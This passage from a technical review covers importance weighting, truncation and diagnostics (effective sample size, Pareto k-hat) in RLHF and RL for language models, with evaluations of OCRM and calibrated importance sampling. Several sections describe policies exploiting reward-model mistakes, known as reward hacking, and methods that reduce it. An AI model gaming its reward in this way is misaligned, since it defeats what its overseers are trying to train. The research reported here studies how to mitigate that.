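Taking the geometric mean of the token ratios requires an exponent of 1 divided by the number of tokens. For responses of 106 tokens, that is about 0.009 for one response and 0.005 for a pair. Ackermann and colleagues say that an exponent of 0.001 approximates the geometric mean at this length, and they recommend this as a guideline, but their exponent is five to nine times too small and would fit about a thousand tokens.

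### How much of the gain comes from the weights?

OCRM differs from PPO in its KL reference, its resets and its retrained reward model. Ackermann and colleagues tested some of these changes separately on Pythia 1B, with one seed.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets of the value function and optimiser | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% |
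| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% |

OCRM gains 9.0 points in two rounds and 12.1 in three. Moving the KL reference, with the original reward model and no weights, gains 7.9 points, which leaves 1.1 or 4.2 points for everything else. The standard deviation between seeds in the main experiment was 1.7 to 2.9 points, so one run per method cannot establish a difference of this size.

The remaining points may not come from the weights. A reward model retrained on the same pairs with equal weights would probably make slightly different mistakes, especially on responses unlike those in the data. A policy that had learned to exploit the old model's mistakes would lose some of that advantage. Ackermann and colleagues did not report testing a reward model retrained with equal weights, so their results cannot separate the effect of weighting from the effect of retraining. Retraining doesn't always help.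 They also tested RLP-SPG, which retrains the reward model on the current policy's responses, using artificial labels based on which answers agree with each other. It reached 57.1% on Pythia 1B, below PPO, although its results varied widely between seeds.

Later work strengthens the case for the KL reference. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly moved the reference while keeping one unweighted reward model. They used the same task and gold model but trained with GRPO and a tuned KL penalty. The win rate rose from 62.2% to 78.1% on Pythia 1B and from 68.5% to 76.4% on Pythia 2.8B. Both results are higher than OCRM's, but the training setups differ too much for a direct comparison.

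Weakening the KL penalty worked less well in both studies. If each round reached its optimum, $k$ rounds with a moving reference would give the same policy as one round with a penalty $k$ times weaker, so the difference must come from how training proceeds. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that long rounds lead the policy to flatter regions, where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the reward. They found that the fixed reward model's loss on the policy's own responses fell during the later part of each round. The policy had therefore moved towards responses that the reward model judged accurately. OCRM instead retrains the reward model to try to make it accurate on the responses the policy already gives. Longer rounds worked better in this study, as they did for OCRM, even though the reward model was never retrained.

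*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a much larger gain for OCRM on Pythia 1B, from 21.0% to 57.6%, but OCRM was run with a single seed. The paper describes OCRM as retraining on the current policy's responses, which would make the weights unnecessary. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the reward model from the effects of the other changes.

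### Evidence that weighting can help

OCRM beat PPO with every exponent that Ackermann and colleagues tried. With two rounds on Pythia 1B, its win rate was 74.3% with an exponent of 0.001, 70.0% with 0.003, 74.3% with 0.01 and 72.2% with 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. This shows that OCRM does not need a carefully chosen exponent. But all these runs presumably also used the new KL reference, and the win rates do not rise or fall steadily with the exponent.

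The exponents ranged widely enough to change the weighting substantially. If the log pair weights were normal with a standard deviation of 30, the ESS would be 99.9% of the sample at an exponent of 0.001 and 44% at 0.03. So stronger weighting did not clearly help or hurt, though with one run for each exponent, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a few points.

Results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B tentatively suggest that the reward model contributes to OCRM's gain. Moving the KL reference alone did not raise the win rate in the 2026 study (82.5% to 82.0%), while OCRM raised it from 80.5% to 89.6%. These are single runs with different algorithms, and retraining the reward model without weights could have produced the extra gain.

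The best evidence for weighting itself comes from a small artificial task with unflattened weights. The policy outputs a point in a square, and the reward is a bumpy surface over it. The source policy is a broad normal distribution around the centre. The reward model has only four hidden units, far too few to fit the whole surface, so it can be accurate only in some regions.

At first, the reward model ranked pairs from the source well. As the policy moved away from the source, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own pairs fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then began to decline. Retraining with exact weights made the reward model accurate around the current policy again. After three such cycles, the policy was close to optimal, while plain PPO had stalled. A new KL reference could not have restored the reward model's accuracy, and retraining without weights would have fitted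 the model to the region around the source again.

Exact weights are practical there because the distributions overlap much more. If the policy has moved one unit from the centre and narrowed to a standard deviation of 0.2 in each direction, the KL divergence for a pair is about 5.3, ignoring the edges of the square. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, about 200 pairs are then enough.

The results on the small task therefore support the theory that weights can correct a limited reward model when the source's data cover what the policy now does. The language-model results support OCRM as a whole, but they provide almost no evidence that its weights help. A direct test would use the gold model to label fresh pairs from the changed policy, then compare how accurately reward models retrained with and without weights predict those labels.

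## Which tokens lose weight under truncation in reinforcement learning?

The experiments with IS-DPO and OCRM could not isolate the effect of capping the weights. Researchers have measured this effect more closely in reinforcement learning, where the source and target policies are often nearly identical and training software can record both probabilities for every token. In this setting, a fixed cap mostly affects tokens the model was unsure about. Whether truncation keeps training stable depends largely on whether the gap between the two policies stays constant or grows.

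### One model, two sets of probabilities

Reinforcement learning systems usually run the same model in two programs. An inference engine, such as vLLM, generates the responses, and a training engine, such as FSDP, computes the gradients. The two engines use the same parameters but round numbers and order their calculations differently, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token. Researchers call this training-inference mismatch. It is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, because a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks are used. The inference engine is then the source policy and the training engine is the target policy, although the developers intended to have only one policy.

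A standard correction multiplies each token's term in the objective by $\min(w, c)$, where $w = p/q$, $p$ is the training engine's probability for the sampled token, and $q is the inference engine's. The cap $c$ is often 2. This weight corrects for the difference between the engines' probabilities for a token given the text before it, but not for the difference in their probabilities of generating that earlier text.

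### Why a fixed cap falls on uncertain tokens

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the ratio into the model's confidence and the disagreement between the engines. They measure the disagreement in log-odds:

$$d = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Exponentiating and multiplying by $1-p$ gives $(1-p)e^d = p/q - p$, and therefore

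$$w = p + (1-p)\,e^d, \qquad w - 1 = (1-p)(e^d - 1).$$

The same disagreement $d$ moves the ratio $w$ far from 1 when $p$ is small but barely moves it when $p$ is close to 1. In 12.3 million tokens from the mixture-of-experts model Qwen1.5-MoE, the typical size of $d$ varied by a factor of only 1.8 across confidence levels, while that of $\log w$ varied by a factor of about 320,000.

The table shows what this means for truncation. Its last column gives the cap that Yu and colleagues propose instead of a fixed one.

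| Training engine's probability | Ratio if the odds differ threefold | Difference in odds needed to reach a cap of 2 | Confidence-dependent cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.8 | 2.1-fold | 3.07 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 3-fold | 2.15 |
| 0.90 | 1.2 | 11-fold | 1.23 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 101-fold | 1.02 |

A cap of 2 therefore truncates quite ordinary disagreements about unlikely tokens but ignores enormous ones about likely tokens.

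Truncation can change which tokens training favours. Suppose the training engine gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the inference engine samples them with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05. Both lead to equally good responses with an advantage of 1, so training should favour neither. With exact weights, the average push on the rarer token's score (the number the model converts into a probability) is $0.8\times(-0.2) + 0.2\times 0.8 = 0$. The rarer token's exact weight is 4, so a cap of 2 halves the second term. The average push becomes −0.08, and the rarer token becomes less likely. If both tokens had an advantage of −1, it would become more likely. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of push "drift". Exact weights cancel it, but truncating the weights of rare tokens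 brings part of it back.

### Calibrated importance sampling

Exact ratios avoid this bias, but they can vary extremely widely. After reinforcement learning on Qwen1.5-MoE, Yu and colleagues compared the engines on 510,915 tokens. $e^d$ averaged 7.07 and $e^{2d}$ averaged 9.2 million. The factor $1-p$ shrinks most of the extreme values, but $((1-p)e^d)^2$ still averaged 22.9, so the mean squared weight is at least that large. A single token with a ratio of about 3,400 could produce this average, so the exact figure is uncertain. Tokens with ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance.

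Their method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), limits the disagreement instead of the ratio. It replaces $e^d$ with $\min(e^d, 1+\lambda)$, which is the same as using the weight

$$\min\big(w,\ 1+\lambda(1-p)\big).$$

With the default $\lambda = 2.3$, CIS starts truncating at a 3.3-fold difference in odds, whatever the token's probability. In practice, it uses a minimum of 0.005 for $1-p$ in this formula, because the stored probabilities are not precise enough for a tighter cap. Without that minimum, rounding errors cause CIS to truncate weights, and average accuracy on the paper's benchmarks falls from 34.8% to 29.0%.

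Yu and colleagues prove an error bound like Ionides's. Any finite cap has a similar bound, so the theorem does not show that CIS is better than a fixed cap. The evidence for CIS comes from measurements of which tokens the bias affects.

For those measurements, they grouped the tokens by $p$ in the model before reinforcement learning. Among tokens with $p$ below 0.3, CIS caused less than half as much bias in the weights as a fixed cap of 2. When $p$ is above about 0.57, the CIS cap is below 2, so it removes more weight than the fixed cap. CIS removed more weight in total, but its bias in the gradient was smaller (0.0064 compared with 0.0078) because confident tokens have small gradients. The gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the model's scores has a length between $1-p$ and about $1.4(1-p)$, so removing weight from a token with $p=0.99$ barely changes the update. CIS also added less variance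 than exact ratios (0.0081 compared with 0.0132). A looser fixed cap would also lower the bias but raise the variance, so comparing one setting of each method does not establish which has the better tradeoff in general.

The number of truncated tokens is again a poor measure of the weight removed. During training, 83% of the tokens that CIS truncated had $p$ of at least 0.9, compared with 25% of those truncated by the cap of 2. But more than half of the weight that CIS removed came from tokens with $p$ below 0.9.

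### Accuracy on three models

Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics problems. The table gives the models' average accuracy (in per cent) on five mathematics benchmarks, with the standard deviation over three seeds. IcePop is a form of masking with a permitted range of 0.5 to 5.

| Treatment of the ratio | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
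|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No separate correction | 31.0 ± 0.2 | 35.8 ± 1.1 | 68.3 ± 0.3 |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 ± 1.2 | 35.5 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.3 |
| Fixed cap of 2 | 31.4 ± 2.5 | 36.0 ± 0.5 | 69.1 ± 0.3 |
| IcePop | 34.2 ± 0.6 | 36.7 ± 0.7 | 69.0 ± 0.5 |
| CIS | 34.8 ± 0.3 | 37.2 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 0.6 |

CIS has the highest average on all three models, but its lead over IcePop is only 0.4 to 0.9 points, about as large as the variation between seeds. Yu and colleagues also tuned CIS on the first model but ran the other methods with default settings.

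Changing the cap had much larger effects. A fixed cap of 1.13 affected 4.3% of tokens on Qwen1.5-MoE, close to the 3.8% for CIS, but average accuracy fell to 8.9%, far below the untrained model's. Truncating a similar share of tokens can therefore be harmless or greatly reduce accuracy, depending on which tokens are truncated.

Accuracy fell even further, to 6.0%, when Yu and colleagues kept the CIS cap but also raised every weight to at least $(1+p)/2$. Training without a separate correction reached 31.0%, although it does not lower small ratios. The two results may not conflict, because the 31.0% run did not recompute probabilities in the training engine, so its PPO ratio presumably had the inference engine's probability in the denominator and already included the mismatch. IcePop, which sets ratios below 0.5 to zero, did well, so lowering small weights further appears to be much safer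 than raising them.

### PPO clipping and the sign of the advantage

PPO clips a different ratio, $\rho$, which compares the current model with the version at the start of the update. Because the gradient of $\rho A$ is $\rho A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, every token that still has a gradient is weighted by its ratio.

| Advantage | Ratio below $1-\epsilon$ | Ratio within the range | Ratio above $1+\epsilon$ |
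|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | $\rho$ | $\rho$ | 0 |
| Negative | 0 | $\rho$ | $\rho$, with no upper limit |

The lower right entry is why many implementations add a second limit for tokens with a negative advantage.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* that, in good responses, GRPO gives the largest updates to tokens that have already become more likely and the smallest to those that have become less likely. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so only the importance ratio determines which tokens get larger updates. A token whose probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1 has a weight of 1/9, while one whose probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.59 has a weight of 1.18. In bad responses this weighting is desirable, because the downward push on a token's probability weakens as the token becomes less likely.

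The ratios averaged about 1.0004 during training and were slightly higher in good responses than in bad ones, so GRPO amplified good responses more than it suppressed bad ones. Wang and colleagues argue that this small difference accumulates over many tokens and updates. When they set all ratios to 1, final accuracy was about the same, but the model's outputs lost variety more slowly.

A second experiment suggests that the uneven weights within responses do more harm. Wang and colleagues gave every token in a good response the response's average ratio. This removed the differences among tokens within each good response but kept the difference between good and bad responses. Training became smoother and accuracy rose. Their method, ASPO, goes further by inverting the ratios in good responses, so the token whose probability fell from 0.9 to 0.1 gets a weight of 9, subject to a limit. Compared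 with GRPO, ASPO raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 61.6% to 65.0% for Qwen3-4B and from 68.8% to 71.8% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Inverted ratios no longer correct the data towards the current model, so these gains show that weights can improve training without being good importance weights.

### Truncating only the weights of bad responses

Like ASPO, TOPR treats good and bad responses differently, but it weights whole responses and truncates importance weights only for the bad ones. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* proves that these weights must be allowed to fall to zero. If they have a minimum $a>0$, the training objective eventually contains the term $-a\log\pi(y)$ for a bad response $y$. The model can increase this term without limit by making $y$ ever less likely, which damages the rest of the network. Without a minimum, the pressure to lower the probability of $y$ fades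 once the model has stopped producing it.

This may explain why raising small weights ruined training for Yu and colleagues. Their minimum weight of $(1+p)/2$ keeps at least half of each token's update, even when the training engine already gives the token almost no probability. PPO clipping doesn't stop these updates from adding up over many batches, because each batch starts from a new reference. They did not test this explanation.

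The TOPR experiments resemble preference training more than most reinforcement learning does, because the model makes a full pass over fixed data while moving away from the version that generated it. The researchers sampled 16 solutions to each grade-school problem from Llama 3 8B and trained the same model on them. Without weights, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. PPO soon stalled because most of the data fell outside its clipping range. DPO did better, and TOPR did best. Symmetric truncation, which caps the weights of both good and bad responses at 1, did about as well as TOPR when good responses were common. When good responses were rare, symmetric truncation reached a slightly higher peak accuracy, but only TOPR could recover good responses that the model had become unlikely to write.

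Exact weights performed as well as TOPR in the default setup, which also clipped the gradient to limit the size of each update. The researchers then relaxed that limit a hundredfold and used data in which 60% of the responses were bad. Under these conditions, training with exact weights made the model worse, raising the share of unusable solutions from 12% to 31%. TOPR still improved the model. Gradient clipping can therefore hide much of the variance that truncation is meant to control.

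### Does truncation cure instability or delay it?

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities are identical to the training engine's, to measure how much harm a mismatch between the two does. Qwen3-30B-A3B reached a reward of 0.753 when trained with VeXact. With the ordinary engine, the reward peaked at 0.574 and then fell to 0.255. Both runs used plain policy-gradient updates without PPO clipping and differed only in the inference engine, so the mismatch alone was enough to cause the collapse.

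PPO clipping did not prevent the reward from collapsing in GRPO training of Qwen3-1.7B. With the ordinary engine and probabilities recomputed by the training engine, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps and later to nearly zero, while with VeXact it stayed around 0.93. The mismatch between the two engines' probabilities shifted the loss more for tokens with negative advantages than for those with positive ones, so it biased the updates as well as adding noise. Truncating token ratios and discarding responses with a large total mismatch kept the reward close to its level with VeXact. The comparison did not include truncation alone, so it does not show whether a cap would have been enough.

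Experiments differ on whether truncating token ratios is enough to prevent collapse. It was enough in tests by Zhang and colleagues, as was halving the learning rate at regular intervals, with or without importance weights. Halving prevented collapse when it started at step 125 or 204, but only postponed it when it started at step 250. Combining truncation with the lower learning rate raised accuracy further, which suggests that truncation alone had not removed all of the problem.

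In *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, truncated weights delayed the breakdown by only a few steps. The developers traced it to responses in which the engines disagreed sharply about a few tokens, or even one. The inference engine might give such a token a probability above 0.4 and the training engine only 0.01. Its ratio is then at most 0.025, so an upper cap does not affect it. The token has almost no weight, but the tokens after it keep weights near 1, even though the training engine would rarely have reached that point. Token ratios do not correct this part of the mismatch. The developers prevented the problem by filtering out such data.

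Li and colleagues offer a way to reconcile some of these findings. They split the logarithm of the ratio into a numerical discrepancy between the engines, which stays roughly constant, and a policy lag, which grows as the model moves away from the version that generated the responses. To create each mismatch separately, they ran one inference engine with up-to-date parameters at reduced precision and another with the starting parameters throughout. The table shows the results for Qwen3-0.6B after 40 steps on arithmetic puzzles. The deviation is the KL divergence from a model trained without mismatch, divided by the usual divergence between two models trained without mismatch. Accuracy without mismatch was 46.5%.

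| Correction | Deviation, reduced precision | Accuracy | Deviation, old parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 14.3 | 26.2% | 699 | 0.0% |
| Ratios capped at 2 | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Capped ratios, drift removed | 1.11 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |

With a constant discrepancy, truncation kept the deviation within the normal variation between runs. With old parameters, it still helped greatly, but the deviation grew from 1.16 at step 20 to 4.5 at step 40. Li and colleagues attribute this growth to a feedback loop in which bias in one update changes the model, which widens the gap and increases the bias in the next update. Subtracting the average push that causes drift reduced the deviation but did not eliminate it. PPO clipping failed because here it compared the model with its version from before each batch, not with the version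 that generated the responses.

On Qwen3-1.7B, the run with capped importance ratios began to diverge from normal training at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the sample. Updating the inference engine to the current parameters whenever this happened, along with other corrections, kept the deviation within twice the normal variation.

### From tokens to preference pairs

The test with old parameters is the closest of these to reweighted preference training, since the source stays fixed while the model changes. It suggests that truncated weights are much better than no weights at first but become less adequate as the gap between them grows. Preference training is at a further disadvantage because new preference pairs need new judgments, whereas Li and colleagues could easily update the inference engine.

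Weights for whole responses also behave very differently from weights for tokens. Yu and colleagues masked responses whose product of token ratios fell outside the range from 0.5 to 2, which discarded 95% of responses. Capping the product at 2 affected about 14%. These responses were only around 300 tokens long and the two policies were almost the same model, so the weights of preference pairs will usually be more extreme.

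The confidence-dependent cap offers no advantage for whole responses. The identity behind it still holds, but a response's total probability is practically zero, so every response gets the same fixed cap of $1+\lambda$, or 3.3. One could apply CIS to each token and multiply the results, but the finding that disagreement hardly depends on confidence comes from two engines running the same parameters, and two different models might disagree in another pattern.

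Some of the token-level problems cannot occur within a DPO pair, because a cap on the pair's weight cannot favour one response over the other the way GRPO's ratios favour good responses. A minimum weight would also be less dangerous than in reinforcement learning, because DPO's gradient shrinks as the model ranks a pair more confidently. But with a small $\beta$ the gradient shrinks slowly, so a minimum weight would keep the model training on pairs whose responses it had long since become unlikely to generate.

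## What do effective sample size and Pareto smoothing reveal about the weights?

The effective sample size (ESS) measures how unequal a set of weights is, which only sometimes indicates how wrong the weighted average will be. In the Qwen3-1.7B experiment, the ESS fell below half the sample just as training began to diverge, but in the hedging example it rose while truncation turned the update in the wrong direction. Pareto k-hat, a newer diagnostic, depends only on the largest weights and misses different problems.

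### The ESS as a ratio of variances

Elvira and colleagues start from two ways to estimate the same target average $I$. One is a plain average over $n$ samples from the target, and the other is a self-normalised average over $n$ weighted samples from the source. The ESS is $n$ times the variance of the first divided by the variance of the second. In large samples this is

$$\text{ESS}_f = n\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(f-I)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[W\,(f-I)^2\big]},$$

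which depends on $f$, the quantity being averaged. The usual formula gets rid of $f$ by assuming that, under the target, the weights are uncorrelated with $(f-I)^2$. The denominator then splits into $\mathbb{E}_\pi[W]$ times the numerator, which leaves

$$\text{ESS} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[W]} = \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[W^2]}.$$

If we estimate the mean squared weight from the sample and divide it by the squared mean weight, in case the weights don't average 1, the formula for the effective sample size becomes $(\sum_i W_i)^2/\sum_i W_i^2$. The statisticians who popularised this formula in the 1990s admitted that the correlation it neglects is not guaranteed to be small. Elvira and colleagues could not find the last step of the derivation in any published article.

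The correlation can matter a great deal. In the three-response example, the formula gives a thousand pairs an ESS of 376. The ratio of variances gives three very different numbers, depending on what one wants to estimate:

| Quantity to estimate | Actual ESS of 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|
| Average loss | 571 |
| Share of the target's pairs that are C, C | 198 |
| Share of the target's pairs that are A, A | 3,787 |

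The formula understates the ESS for the loss because the pair with the largest weight, C, C, has a loss close to the average. It overstates the ESS for estimating how often the target writes C, C. For estimating the frequency of A, A, the weighted sample is better than direct sampling from the target, since the source writes that pair six times as often. The formula can't show this because its value never exceeds $n$. One can estimate the ESS for a particular loss from the same sample, as $\sum_i \bar w_i(f_i-\hat I)^2 \big/ \sum_i \bar w_i^2(f_i-\hat I)^2$, where the $\bar w_i$ are the weights divided by their sum.

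A more serious problem is that the formula uses only the weights in the sample. Under the lognormal model, 10,000 pairs of 400-token responses are equivalent to about three pairs from the target, but a typical sample of that size gives an ESS of around 50 because it lacks the enormous weights that make up most of the mean square. If the source never produces a behaviour, the ESS can rise, as it did when C was missing from the three-response example. The formula also never gives a value below 1, even when the variance is infinite and the true ESS is zero.

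Another flaw in the ESS of truncated weights is that lowering the cap can never reduce it. Let $A$ be the sum of the truncated weights and $B$ the sum of their squares, so that the ESS is $A^2/B$. Raising the cap $c$ slightly changes the ESS in proportion to $B-cA$, which is never positive because no truncated weight exceeds $c$, so $B \le cA$. A developer who chose the cap with the highest ESS would therefore pick one so low that all the weights are equal, and equal weights don't correct the data. The ESS of the raw weights at least reflects the mismatch between the two models.

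### Smoothing the largest weights

Pareto smoothing starts from the idea that the largest weights in a sample are mostly noise individually but carry information as a group. In the version that Vehtari and colleagues published in 2024, the method works as follows for $n$ weights:

1. Take the $M$ largest weights, where $M$ is the smaller of $0.2n$ and $3\sqrt n$, rounded down. The next largest weight is the threshold $u$.
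2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to these $M$ weights. It has a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $k$, and the probability of exceeding $y$ is $\big(1+k(y-u)/\sigma\big)^{-1/k}$. The fitted shape is Pareto k-hat.
3. Replace the $M$ weights, from smallest to largest, with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution. These approximate the values one would expect on average for the smallest of $M$ draws, the next smallest and so on. The $z$-th value is
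$$u+\frac{\sigma}{k}\left[\Big(1-\frac{z-\frac12}{M}\Big)^{-k}-1\right].$$
4. Lower any new weight that exceeds the largest raw weight to that value.

Suppose a tail has five weights above a threshold of 5, and the fitted distribution has $\sigma=4$ and $k=0.5$.

| Treatment | Smallest | | | | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 5.3 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 12 | 40 |
| Pareto smoothing | 5.4 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 22.3 |
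| Truncation at 10 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 |

Smoothing roughly halves the largest weight but keeps the five in the same order. It amounts to truncating all of them at $u$ and then adding back an estimate of what truncation removed. If the largest raw weight had been 20, the fourth step would have lowered 22.3 to 20.

### Bias and variance compared with truncation

Vehtari and colleagues compared smoothing with Ionides's cap of $\sqrt n$ times the average weight, using weights that follow an exact Pareto distribution. The target was an exponential distribution with rate 1, and the source was an exponential distribution with a higher rate $\theta$. The weights then have tail shape $k=1-1/\theta$, and their variance is infinite when $\theta$ exceeds 2. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of six values of $\theta$.

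At $\theta=3$, exact weights had the least bias but the most variance, and truncation had the most bias. Pareto smoothing had much less bias than truncation and only slightly more variance, and its root mean squared error was lower than that of exact weights for every source. Truncation did slightly better than smoothing in one setting, at $\theta=2$ with intermediate sample sizes.

Ionides's theory explains the exception. If the density of the weights falls off like $w^{-(\alpha+2)}$, the tail has shape $k=1/(1+\alpha)$, and the best cap for a heavy tail is of order $n^{1/(1+\alpha)}=n^k$. The largest smoothed weight also grows like $n^k$. Pareto smoothing therefore limits the weights at about the best rate by estimating the tail from the data, whereas Ionides had to choose a rate without knowing $\alpha$. At $\theta=2$, $k$ is 0.5, so the standard cap of $\sqrt n$ also grows at the best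 rate.

For heavier tails, the cap of $\sqrt n$ is too low. At $k=2/3$, the error from smoothing shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$ and the bias from truncation like $n^{-1/4}$. A hundred times as many samples therefore reduces the smoothing error by a factor of 4.6 and the truncation bias by a factor of 3.2. For milder tails, up to a $k$ of about 0.65, the two methods needed similar sample sizes to reach the same error in the simulations.

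Smoothing also had the lowest error in all five tests with normal and Student-t distributions in 16 or 32 dimensions. Truncation sometimes failed abruptly in these tests because its cap depends on the average weight. A single enormous weight raised the average, and therefore the cap, so much that other large weights were not truncated. That weight had less influence on the Pareto fit, which uses the whole tail.

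Smoothing helps little when the weights already vary little. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (Tan, Walker and Everitt, 2026) added it to a method that moves samples from the source to the target through a series of intermediate distributions, and found only minimal benefits because the short steps had already removed most of the variance. Smoothing also puts no fixed limit on the influence of a single pair, and developers often cap weights in training to get such a limit.

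### Reading Pareto k-hat

A generalised Pareto distribution with positive shape $k$ has finite moments only up to order $1/k$. If $k$ is below 0.5, the weights have finite variance, and the error of the exact estimate shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. If $k$ is between 0.5 and 1, the variance is infinite but the mean exists. The true $k$ of importance weights is always below 1, because the weights average 1, but its estimate, $\hat k$, can be higher. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, note that multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves $\hat k$ unchanged, so $\hat k$ can also be used when the weights are known only up to a constant factor.

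With smoothed weights, the error increases gradually as $k$ passes 0.5. For larger $k$, the error shrinks roughly like $n^{k-1}$ as the sample size $n$ grows, so the required sample increases quickly with $k$. At $k=0.7$, halving the error takes about ten times as many samples, compared with four times in the ordinary case. Vehtari and colleagues give $10^{1/(1-k)}$ as a rule of thumb for the minimum sample size, which is 100 at $k=0.5$, about 2,200 at 0.7, 100,000 at 0.8 and ten billion at 0.9.

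Solving the rule for $k$ gives the largest acceptable k-hat for a sample of size $n$:

$$\hat k < \min\!\Big(1-\frac{1}{\log_{10} n},\ 0.7\Big).$$

The upper limit of 0.7 applies however large the sample is, because above 0.7 bias makes up most of the error and the estimated standard error, which measures only variance, becomes too small. The 2017 preprint used 0.7 for every sample size. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) uses the newer rule and notes that this rule gives 0.7 for samples of more than 2,200 draws.

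| Pairs | Weights in the tail | Largest acceptable k-hat |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 0.70 |

Twelve tail weights are too few for a reliable fit. To keep small samples from giving wild values, Vehtari and colleagues pull the estimate towards 0.5 as if ten extra observations supported that value:

$$\hat k = \frac{M\hat k_{\text{fit}} + 10\times 0.5}{M+10}.$$

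With $M=12$ tail weights, the adjustment changes a fitted shape of 0 to 0.23 and a fitted shape of 1 to 0.77. By the standard large-sample formula, the standard error of the fitted shape is $(1+k)/\sqrt M$. At $k=0.5$, this is 0.43 for 12 tail weights (about 0.24 after the adjustment) and 0.09 for 300. We can hardly distinguish a harmless tail from a dangerous one with one batch of 64 pairs, but we usually can with 10,000 pairs.

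Good evidence from outside simulations supports the k-hat threshold of 0.7. Vehtari and colleagues used importance weights to predict how statistical models of 105 protein datasets would change if one observation were left out, then refitted the models to check the predictions. The estimated errors were accurate when k-hat was below 0.7 and too small when it was above.

k-hat has one advantage over the ESS that Chatterjee and Diaconis asked for in a diagnostic. The ESS is itself an importance-sampling estimate, of the mean squared weight, so it fails in the same samples as the average it is supposed to check. k-hat extrapolates from the shape of the tail instead. Chatterjee and Diaconis proposed another alternative, the largest weight as a share of the total, with a limit such as 1%. It is easy to compute, but Vehtari and colleagues point out that it varies a lot from sample to sample even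 when $n$ is large.

### Why k-hat needs raw weights

Truncation cuts off the tail that k-hat is meant to measure. In the lognormal model for 400-token responses, a cap of $e$ lowers the weights of about 390 pairs in 10,000. All 300 weights in the tail then equal the cap, so the tail has no shape to fit. A higher cap leaves some variation but still makes the tail look shorter than it is.

Other treatments hide the tail less obviously. Flattening with a power $\eta$ multiplies the shape of a Pareto tail by $\eta$, so a power of 0.5 turns a $k$ of 0.9 into a reassuring 0.45. Relative weights are bounded above, so their true $k$ is never positive. In each case, a low k-hat for the modified weights shows that the average computed with them is stable, but not how far it is from the target average.

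The weights also have to cover the whole response. Yao and colleagues prove that the true $k$ for a single component of the samples is never larger than for the samples as a whole, so weights based only on the first sentence, for example, could pass the test even if the weights for the full responses would fail.

### Bounded and lognormal weights

For many weight distributions, the true $k$ does not indicate how a realistic sample behaves. If the weights have an upper bound, all their moments are finite and $k$ is negative. Lognormal weights have a true $k$ of 0, whatever their spread. In both cases the variance is finite, and the exact estimate eventually converges at the usual rate.

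k-hat describes the part of the tail that the sample has reached. For 10,000 lognormal pairs, fitting the top 300 weights gives a k-hat of about 0.35 for 100-token responses and about 0.9 for 400-token responses. The second value is far above 0.7, although the true $k$ is the same. This is the right warning, since exact weights are far less accurate at 400 tokens. In a batch of only 64 pairs, the tail starts much closer to the middle of the distribution. k-hat is then about 0.46 on average for the 100-token pairs, almost exactly at the threshold of 0.45, so they will pass or fail largely by chance.

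Vehtari and colleagues show the same effect for bounded weights, using a normal target and a Student-t source with heavier tails. In 1,024 dimensions, the largest possible weight is about $2\times10^{77}$, and no weight in a sample of 10,000 comes near it. Even in 128 dimensions, only a few of the 10,000 weights are noticeably different from zero, and k-hat is well above 0.7. In a one-dimensional example where sampled weights can come close to the bound, k-hat falls from 0.64 with 100 samples to −0.28 with 100,000. Responses behave like the high-dimensional case. If no token's ratio can exceed 2, the bound on the weight of a 100-token response is $2^{100}$, which is too large to be useful in practice.

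An estimate can be accurate even when k-hat is high. Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, discuss estimates that stayed close to the correct value with k-hat above 0.7. If a heavy-looking tail ends at some unknown point, k-hat cannot show how much error remains. A low k-hat can also mislead, because the sample may lack an important behaviour or the weights may have the wrong denominator. Vehtari and Bockting note more generally that an error estimate can fail for the same reasons as the average when both are computed from the same samples.

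### From removed weight to a worst-case bias

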